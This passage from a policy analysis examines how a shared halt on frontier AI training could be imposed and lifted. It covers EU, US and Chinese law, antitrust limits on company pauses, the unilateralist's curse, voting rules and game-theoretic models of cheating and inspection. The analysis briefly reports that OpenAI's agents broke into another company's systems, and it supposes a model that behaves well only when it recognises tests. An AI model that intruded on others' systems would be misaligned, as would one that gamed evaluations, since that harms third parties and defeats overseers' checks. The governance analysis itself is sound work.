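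Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into use. The Commission could keep a finished American model out of Europe, much as EASA kept the 737 MAX out of European airspace, but it could not order OpenAI to stop training a new one in the United States. The threat of losing European customers might still persuade a company to wait.

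The United States relies on voluntary arrangements. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office and issued a new order in June 2026 (CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, 2026). The new order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. The administration had not published the framework by 9 September, and a group of organisations complained about this in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Even if officials used the reviews to ask a company to wait, the public might not learn what the company had to do before proceeding.

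On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) confirms that it creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor could tell a company's board that a restart was premature, but the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to prevent the restart.

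No American agency has the power to halt an AI training run the way the FDA can place a clinical trial on hold. The government might try to use emergency powers, or a court might order a particular company to stop, but either would have to improvise both the halt and the rules for ending it.

China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, cover services that companies offer to the public and exempt models developed only for internal use. The government has plenty of informal influence over Chinese companies, so it could probably stop a training run without a specific law. A broader law has been under discussion since 2023, when the State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its annual legislative plan.

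The American and Chinese governments have discussed the risks of AI but have announced no agreement on halting training. Their officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not limit the training of AI models.

No international body can order a halt on AI training or lift one. The European Commission's decisions apply in all 27 EU countries, but only to the EU market. The American government does not want a global authority. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of its delegation's speech in February. Later that year, all G20 members, including China, endorsed non-binding principles that encourage countries not to create new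 AI regulators.

### Could companies agree to halt together?

Without a law, the companies might try to arrange a shared halt themselves. In August, the leading companies signed a joint letter about "pacing the frontier", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

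But American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Pausing at about the same time would probably not break it, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors does not support a claim without facts suggesting an agreement. Companies may also lobby the government together for rules that would limit competition.

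The pauses of 2026 look uncoordinated. Axios reported that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic's delay came three months later and covered a different stage of training.

An explicit agreement would be riskier, even with good motives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. An AI developer might argue that its case is different because a short halt on dangerous training leaves companies free to compete in everything else, but it would be taking a considerable legal risk.

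Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as a major obstacle to their plan. The antitrust risk depends on which version of the plan companies follow. It is fairly low for a company that pauses by its own choice or because the law requires it, and arises mostly in the two versions in which competitors promise each other to pause.

Antitrust law affects the end of a shared halt even more than the beginning. A company that restarts on its own is competing, which antitrust law exists to protect, but one that holds off training because it promised its rivals it would wait for them may be breaking the law. A promise that nobody restarts until everyone is satisfied would be the most useful agreement for keeping a shared halt in place, but it is also among the hardest to defend in court.

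A government could remove most of this problem by ordering the halt itself or by exempting companies from antitrust law. A smaller step would be for antitrust regulators to issue guidance clarifying that companies may share test results and warnings. Guidance would help less with a joint promise not to restart, because private plaintiffs could still sue and courts would not have to follow the regulators' view.

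## If each country could lift a shared AI training halt alone

The easiest shared halt for governments to negotiate would copy the 2020 vaccine trial pause. Several countries would stop the same kind of training, and each would keep the power to let it resume at home, so no government would give up any authority. This worked well enough for the vaccine, mainly because a mistaken restart in one country would have harmed almost nobody in the others.

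### How far the comparison with the vaccine goes

In both a vaccine trial pause and an AI training halt, officials in several countries have to judge an uncertain danger from limited evidence, most of which belongs to the organisation that wants to restart. Careful officials can read the same evidence and disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. Once one country has restarted, the others are tempted to adopt its conclusion. But the two cases differ in how a restart affects everyone else.

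| | Vaccine trials in 2020 | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk of an early restart? | Volunteers in the country that restarts | Potentially everyone |
| Does it give others useful safety data? | Yes, on the same vaccine | Some, but on a different model, and often secret |
| What does a country lose by waiting? | Time against the disease | Time, and perhaps ground to its rivals |
| Can others see the restart? | Almost certainly | Only with inspections |
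| Can the country undo it? | Yes, except for injections already given | Only if the model and methods have not spread |

If British reviewers had been wrong to let the trial resume in September 2020, the harm would have fallen on British volunteers, who had at least signed consent forms. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat losing control of superintelligence as a cost that falls on both the developer and its rivals. People in a country that kept its halt would bear that cost without having consented. Smaller accidents can spread too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

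A restarted vaccine trial also produced evidence that every other regulator could use, because the next volunteer received the same product as the last. A training run produces a new model, which may have abilities that earlier ones lacked, so past runs without incident are weaker evidence about the next run than past vaccinations were about the next volunteer. The details that would help a foreign official judge the risk might also help a foreign developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. AstraZeneca could show regulators a patient's records in confidence without helping a competitor, but an AI company may especially want to keep its evidence from a rival government's experts.

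Nobody could secretly restart a phase 3 trial, which needs thousands of volunteers and many clinics. Training is easier to hide because a busy data centre could be using the same chips to train a new model or to serve customers with an old one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes one proposed remedy, Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under this plan, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips, and train only in audited data centres. Much of what the plan requires does not exist yet. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development deliberately.

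A drug regulator that regretted a restart could stop injections the next day. A government could stop a training run just as fast, but it could not take back stolen weights or a published training method. Rivals that had resumed training in response might also refuse to stop again.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why letting anyone act alone leads to too much action, even when everyone means well. Suppose any of several people can take a step that affects all of them. Each wants what is best for the group, but can only estimate whether the step would help or harm it. If nobody waits for the others, the most optimistic person decides, and the most optimistic of several estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, called the winner's curse, because the winner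 tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

In the mathematical version, the step has a true value V, which is negative if it does harm. Each of N people sees V plus a random error, and acts if the total is above zero. If the errors are independent and F is their cumulative distribution function, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − F(−V)^N. When V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, one person would act wrongly about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is about 58%.

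In a simpler example, five countries share a training halt, and each has an authority that decides whether training is safe enough to resume. Each authority has a 10% chance of approving training if it is unsafe and an 80% chance if it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a restart depends heavily on how many approvals it needs.

| Approvals needed | Restart if training is unsafe | Restart if training is safe |
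|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 99.97% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

The first figure is 1 − 0.9⁵, because the halt holds only if all five authorities avoid the mistake. Majority voting does well in both situations. Unanimity prevents almost all dangerous restarts, but it also blocks two out of three safe ones.

A long halt would also be reviewed more than once. If the authorities reviewed it every six months for two years, and their mistakes in each review were independent of earlier ones, the chance that at least one of them would wrongly restart training would reach 88%. Under majority voting, the chance of a wrongful restart would be about 3%. Requiring unanimity would also be less likely to block safe training over the whole period, because there would be an 80% chance that all five authorities would approve it in at least one of the four reviews.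 Real authorities would probably repeat some of their mistakes, so repeated reviews would change the odds less than this.

Fewer than five countries may matter. A government can endanger others by lifting its halt only if someone in its territory has the chips and expertise to train a dangerous model. With two such countries, the chance of a mistaken restart is 19% if either can act alone and 1% if both must agree. But a small country could quickly become another by inviting a foreign company to build data centres there.

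The curse barely applied to the vaccine trials. Five regulators acting separately were more likely than one to make a mistake somewhere, but a mistake in one country would have mostly affected only that country's trial.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a remedy that a country could adopt without any treaty. If the other countries are competent and honest, an authority that wants to restart alone should treat their refusal as evidence that it has underestimated the danger, and demand a higher expected benefit before acting. In one version of their model, the best threshold rises from zero for a single decision-maker to 0.54 standard deviations for two and 1 for four. Governments would find it hard to treat a rival's refusal this way, since they would suspect the rival of wanting to hold them back.

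*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' concession in the original paper that history does not clearly show that conformity is better, since dissidents and mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably would not have. Bostrom and colleagues answer that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it.

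That answer gives little support to letting each country lift an AI halt alone. Companies and governments already have strong commercial and military reasons to train, so they hardly need more pressure to resume. The critic's point would be stronger if a halt had lasted for years and the officials running it had become attached to it.

### When the authorities share their evidence

The small percentages for majority voting and unanimity hold only if the authorities make mistakes independently. In 2020, the regulators relied on one patient's doctors for the medical facts. AI authorities might all rely on one developer's tests, and a model that behaved well only because it recognised the tests could fool all of them.

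Suppose each authority is as reliable as before, but half its chance of error comes from a fault in the shared file that misleads all five. In the extreme case, they all adopt a single conclusion.

| Approvals needed | Unsafe restart, half of errors shared | Unsafe restart, all errors shared | Safe restart, half of errors shared | Safe restart, all errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 28% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
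| A majority | 5% | 10% | 89% | 80% |
| All five | 5% | 10% | 50% | 80% |

Sharing evidence makes the any-one rule safer, because some of the countries' mistakes coincide instead of adding up. But it removes most of the protection the other two rules provide. Under unanimity, the chance of a dangerous restart rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20, and requiring more countries to agree would barely reduce it. Paying a second team to run its own tests would do more good than adding a sixth country that reads the same report.

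A shared file can still be useful. The example holds each authority's error rate at 10%, but an authority with the full evidence should make fewer mistakes than one working from press releases. The risk comes from sharing the developer's conclusions, or a single set of tests, and then counting each authority that reads them as a separate check.

### When countries compete

The authorities in these examples care only about the common good, but real governments would also want to stay ahead of each other. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two countries that could each secretly resume training. Each country values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4, and the two share control equally if they both halt or both train. Training subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and halting subtracts 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both halt, 20% if only one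 trains and 40% if both train.

A country's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe times what it would then have, minus its costs. If both countries halt, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that lifts its halt alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The table's last column changes only the risk when one country trains alone, from 20% to 40%.

| What the countries do | Lifting alone pays | Lifting alone does not pay |
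|---|---|---|
| Both keep the halt | 2.5 each | 2.5 each |
| One lifts it alone | 3.2, and 0.6 for the other | 2.2, and 0.4 for the other |
| Both lift it | 1.0 each | 1.0 each |

With Gan's original numbers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a mutual halt to a race, but each does better by training whatever the other does, so without monitoring both train and end up with 1.0 each. With the higher risk, a country that expects its rival to stay halted prefers to stay halted too. This is true once the risk from one country training alone passes 34%.

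Even then the halt is fragile, because a country that expects its rival to train does better by training too, getting 1.0 instead of 0.4. An honest mistake by one authority could therefore end the halt everywhere, with other governments restarting in self-defence even though they still believed training was unsafe. Nothing comparable happened in 2020, when Brazil could have kept its trial closed for another month without losing anything to Britain.

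Roussel and colleagues reach similar conclusions from a different model, in which a country that races to superintelligence and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of it. They distinguish four situations:

- In *Preemption*, the only stable outcome is a race.
- In *Trust*, both countries prefer a mutual pause but race if they expect the other to.
- In *Safe Harmony*, each pauses whatever the other does.
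- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the country behind it races to catch up.

Which one applies depends mostly on how bad each government thinks losing control would be. In one case, two countries are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The paper's formulas then imply that a mutual pause is stable once a government considers losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A government would pause while its rival raced only if it put that ratio at 8.9 or more. If it is less clear which country would win, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

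The paper shows that self-interest does not always favour racing, but it probably makes a halt look easier than it is. In the model, a country that pauses can still build superintelligence safely and win, so its "pause" resembles very careful development more than a halt. Each country in the model also chooses only once. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper cites President Biden's 2023 order as evidence that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but his successor scrapped it.

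The disagreement therefore depends largely on what governments believe. A government that believes uncontrolled AI would end humanity has little to gain from lifting a halt first. Others fear a rival's success more than uncontrolled AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing down but warns that not building AI at all could leave it to authoritarian powers.

### Why the right to restart can protect a halt

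If a country can gain by lifting the halt alone, the halt needs some way to discourage cheating. In Gan's model, the other country's ability to resume training deters cheating. A country that trains secretly gets a payoff of 3.2 if nobody notices in time, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out and resumes training. Cooperating yields 2.5, and the average payoff from cheating falls to that level when the chance of timely detection reaches 32%.

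That requirement is encouragingly low, but 68% of cheating attempts would still succeed. It is enough only if governments calculate as they do in the model. A leader who was reckless, or convinced that the rival was already cheating, might cheat anyway.

The deterrent also weakens with time. In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. It takes longer than six months because the follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and has less to learn as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the halt, so a secret programme could catch up faster the longer the halt lasts. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months. Inspectors then have to find it sooner, which costs more. At about month 19, the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more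 than the halt is worth to either country.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the halt is workable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |
| Restarting takes one month after detection | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months after detection | 10.9 |

The problem is worse between close rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the halt, too soon for the agreement to work at the original monitoring cost.

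These dates are only illustrations, because the model's values for survival and control aren't based on evidence. Gan also acknowledges that the cheating country in the main example would still lose the race to build AI that outperforms top experts in every field, so cheating matters in that example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. But it still seems true that a halt gives a cheater a head start if it allows another country weeks of deliberation before it can respond. A response that took as long as the FDA's 47-day halt would shorten the time that the agreement stays workable by between four and eight months.

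Extreme danger can also weaken the deterrent. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather let a cheater continue than race against it. The leader's threat to restart would not be credible until about six months of safety research had made a race less deadly.

### What 47 days of waiting could cost

A country that waits 47 days while a rival trains could fall further behind than it would have a year earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, a baseline given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At that pace, the models improve as much in 47 days as they used to in 94.

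*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives an estimated acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the evaluators analyse the benchmarks. At those rates, 47 days would bring as much progress as 52 to 136 days at the earlier pace. Including models from other companies gives an estimate of 1.4 times, or 66 days, which may be more relevant to a country whose rival's companies are slower than Anthropic. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

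A 47-day wait in 2027 could mean more lost research progress than one now if better models make researchers faster still. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast to double overall progress, since research also depends on computing power, which AI does not speed up in the same way. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment.

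But how much a country loses by halting depends on what it stops. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, and a country that halted training could keep using existing models for research. Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is almost as long as the American vaccine halt. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues.

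By contrast, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the effect of Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using new models for AI research. They find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait, like Anthropic's, would delay it by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the rule applies to each new model. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently support each other.

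A halt that sets a country back only two or three days also gives safety researchers only two or three more days. Governments would have to stop most capability research, not just the largest training runs, to gain close to 47 days. A halt that broad would be harder to inspect and more expensive to comply with.

If every country kept the halt, none would gain those 94 days of progress on a rival, but the delay could still do serious harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI brings cures forward as he expects, a pause will lead to some patients' deaths, as a slower vaccine would have. It is hard to compare those deaths with a small chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, but anyone writing a restart rule has to do so somehow.

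A leading country would probably keep its lead through a 47-day wait, even if it waited alone. In Gan's main example, the follower needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped, and even a follower with equal computing power needs more than four months. A leader could therefore wait for one careful review, but it could lose its lead if it began a new one every time someone raised another question.

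### Six ways to decide on a restart

Letting any one country lift the halt is quick and respects national authority. That suited the vaccine trials, but for AI it combines the 41% chance of a mistaken restart with a strong incentive for other countries to follow. It also rewards the government with the lowest standard of proof. Countries might still accept this arrangement as a first step, because even a weak agreement could establish inspections and a habit of sharing warnings, but they shouldn't expect it to hold once training looks profitable.

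Majority voting is the best of the simple rules if the authorities are honest and at least partly independent, but choosing the voters is difficult. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to act may favour action, since it excludes some who chose not to develop the ability because they thought it dangerous. A vote on the AI halt limited to countries with frontier developers would have this bias. A vote of every affected country would avoid it, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept being outvoted.

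A unanimity rule would reassure each major power that the other could not restart without its consent. But it would block many safe restarts, and it would be dangerous if a country were secretly training. That country would benefit from keeping everyone else halted, and could vote against every restart, including one meant as a response to its own cheating. The rule therefore needs an exception that lets countries respond quickly once inspectors have confirmed a breach.

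One country could act as lead assessor and examine the restart fully, while the others would have a fixed time to object, roughly as in the EU's procedure for clinical trials. Silence would count as consent. Suppose each of the other four countries has a 50% chance of doing its own review, and all five have the same independent error rates as before. If one objection blocks a restart, unsafe training is approved 0.9% of the time and safe training 52%. If two countries must object to block it, the figures are 3.9% and 76%. The one-objection rule is as safe as majority voting and takes less work, but it blocks many more safe restarts.

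Much would depend on which country leads the assessment. The FAA's approval of the original 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a country assess its own most important company. A rival country would have the opposite bias, and the company would resist giving it the file. A technically capable third country might be the least bad choice, with inspectors from both major powers observing its tests.

Under a common evidence file with a deadline, every country would receive the same material on the same day and have to decide by a set date. Sharing the material this way addresses the main cause of delay in 2020, when the FDA seems to have waited weeks for data it needed. The deadline also protects against endless requests for more data. But someone has to decide what happens if the deadline passes without agreement. If training resumes automatically, a developer can gain by sending a thin file late.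 If the halt continues automatically, a reluctant country can prolong it by doing nothing.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Other governments would have seen the conclusions about Anthropic's progress but, after the company's redactions, not most of the evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic did let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. An international agreement could also let inspectors from several countries read the full file on the developer's premises, without taking copies, and each country's inspectors could then report their own judgement. Inspectors might still learn useful secrets, so governments would have to decide how much technical advantage to give up for a more reliable decision.

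Staged restarts would let a small, closely watched training run go first and require another review before a larger one. This makes mistakes easier to correct, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo an action. Two majority votes with independent errors would let unsafe training reach the second stage only 0.007% of the time, while safe training would reach it 89% of the time. If both votes had to be unanimous, safe training would reach it only 11% of the time, so staging works badly with a veto at every step.

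Stages are also the closest equivalent to learning from a trial's early volunteers. They help less if dangerous abilities appear only in large models, because the small runs would then give false reassurance. Countries would also have to move between stages together, because a country that could go directly to the largest run while the others waited for results would gain a lead over them.

Events after the restart may matter as much as the vote. In Gan's simulations, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe if the first country to reach the final milestone ends the danger for both, but a 79% risk if each country carries on separately until it reaches the milestone. The gap arises partly because the model assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's speed. A restart rule that required both countries to share safety research would therefore be more valuable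 than one that only chose the right date.

The most promising arrangement is probably a combination in which all members would receive the same file and at least two separate teams would test the model. A lead assessor would recommend each stage, and an objection would count only if a second country supported it. A confirmed breach by one member would release the others from the halt within days. With only two members, requiring a second country's support would be meaningless unless they let outsiders take part, so the agreement would work better with a few more members, even if only two of them could train the most advanced models.

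### Rival vetoes, permanent halts and countries that stay out

The obvious objection to joint rules is that they give a rival a veto over a country's most important industry. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this as the same curse in reverse, because when anyone can block an action, the most pessimistic participant decides. Their example is the United Nations Security Council. Some vetoes there may reflect honest disagreement about the common good, but others presumably serve national interests, even though the members casting them tend to say they are acting for the common good.

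A country that vetoed resuming AI training would at least have to keep its own companies halted too, unlike a Security Council member blocking action against an ally. That would discourage vetoes meant only to hold back a rival. The protection is weakest if the country is behind, since it gives up less by waiting, and it fails if the country is cheating on the halt. Purely strategic objections would be harder if each one needed published reasons and a second supporter, and if it expired after a few months unless the objecting country produced new evidence.

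Countries could also keep the right to leave after giving notice. A rival could then delay another country's return to training but not veto it. Each country could again lift the halt alone, but it would have to do so openly, and others would have time to prepare or negotiate. The notice period would need to be long enough for a real review but short enough that a government would not prefer to cheat.

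Joint rules might also make a halt permanent, especially if officials are blamed more for an accident than for benefits people never received. Encouragingly, at least one joint halt did end. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming. But the scientists were not running rival military programmes, and they could agree without asking governments to trust each other.

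A treaty could make the halt expire unless its members renewed it, which would put the burden on those who wanted to keep it. The voting rule for renewal would matter as much as the rule for lifting. If renewal needed everyone's consent, any one country could end the halt by refusing, which would bring back the unilateralist's curse. Renewal by majority vote would avoid this.

How much to worry about a permanent halt depends on how long safety research needs. Lifland thinks that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowing down. If so, a two-year expiry date would be a serious danger. Someone who expects good answers within months would see a ten-year halt as a terrible waste. Gan concludes that halts are more likely to collapse early than to last forever, because growing computing power makes it easier to hide cheating for long enough to matter. Governments designing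 a halt should probably put more effort into making it last as long as planned than into guaranteeing that it ends.

Finally, strict rules might discourage countries from joining. A government confident of winning a race has less reason to bind itself. In Gan's main example, if the leader expects to gain 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower also has more reason to cheat, and the agreement stops being workable at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. The weaker country may need something in return for its restraint, which could include shared safety research. When both countries do equally good safety work under inspection, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes more valuable while cheating does not.

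Joint rules also give countries a reason to join. Under the any-one rule, a government that stops training could find that its rival has restarted, so it may reasonably decide not to stop at all. A promise that no country can restart alone, backed by inspections, makes halting less risky for each member.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest excluding any country that wants a vote but will not accept the result, partly because it is unfair to influence others' choices without accepting the same limits. Exclusion would work against a country with few chips but would do little against the United States or China, whose absence would leave every other member halted while the most capable developers continued. If negotiations with China fail, Lifland's fallback is for the United States to resume as slowly as it can without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down by other means. That would still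 gain some time, but the United States would have to keep watching China and could never be sure how much time it had.
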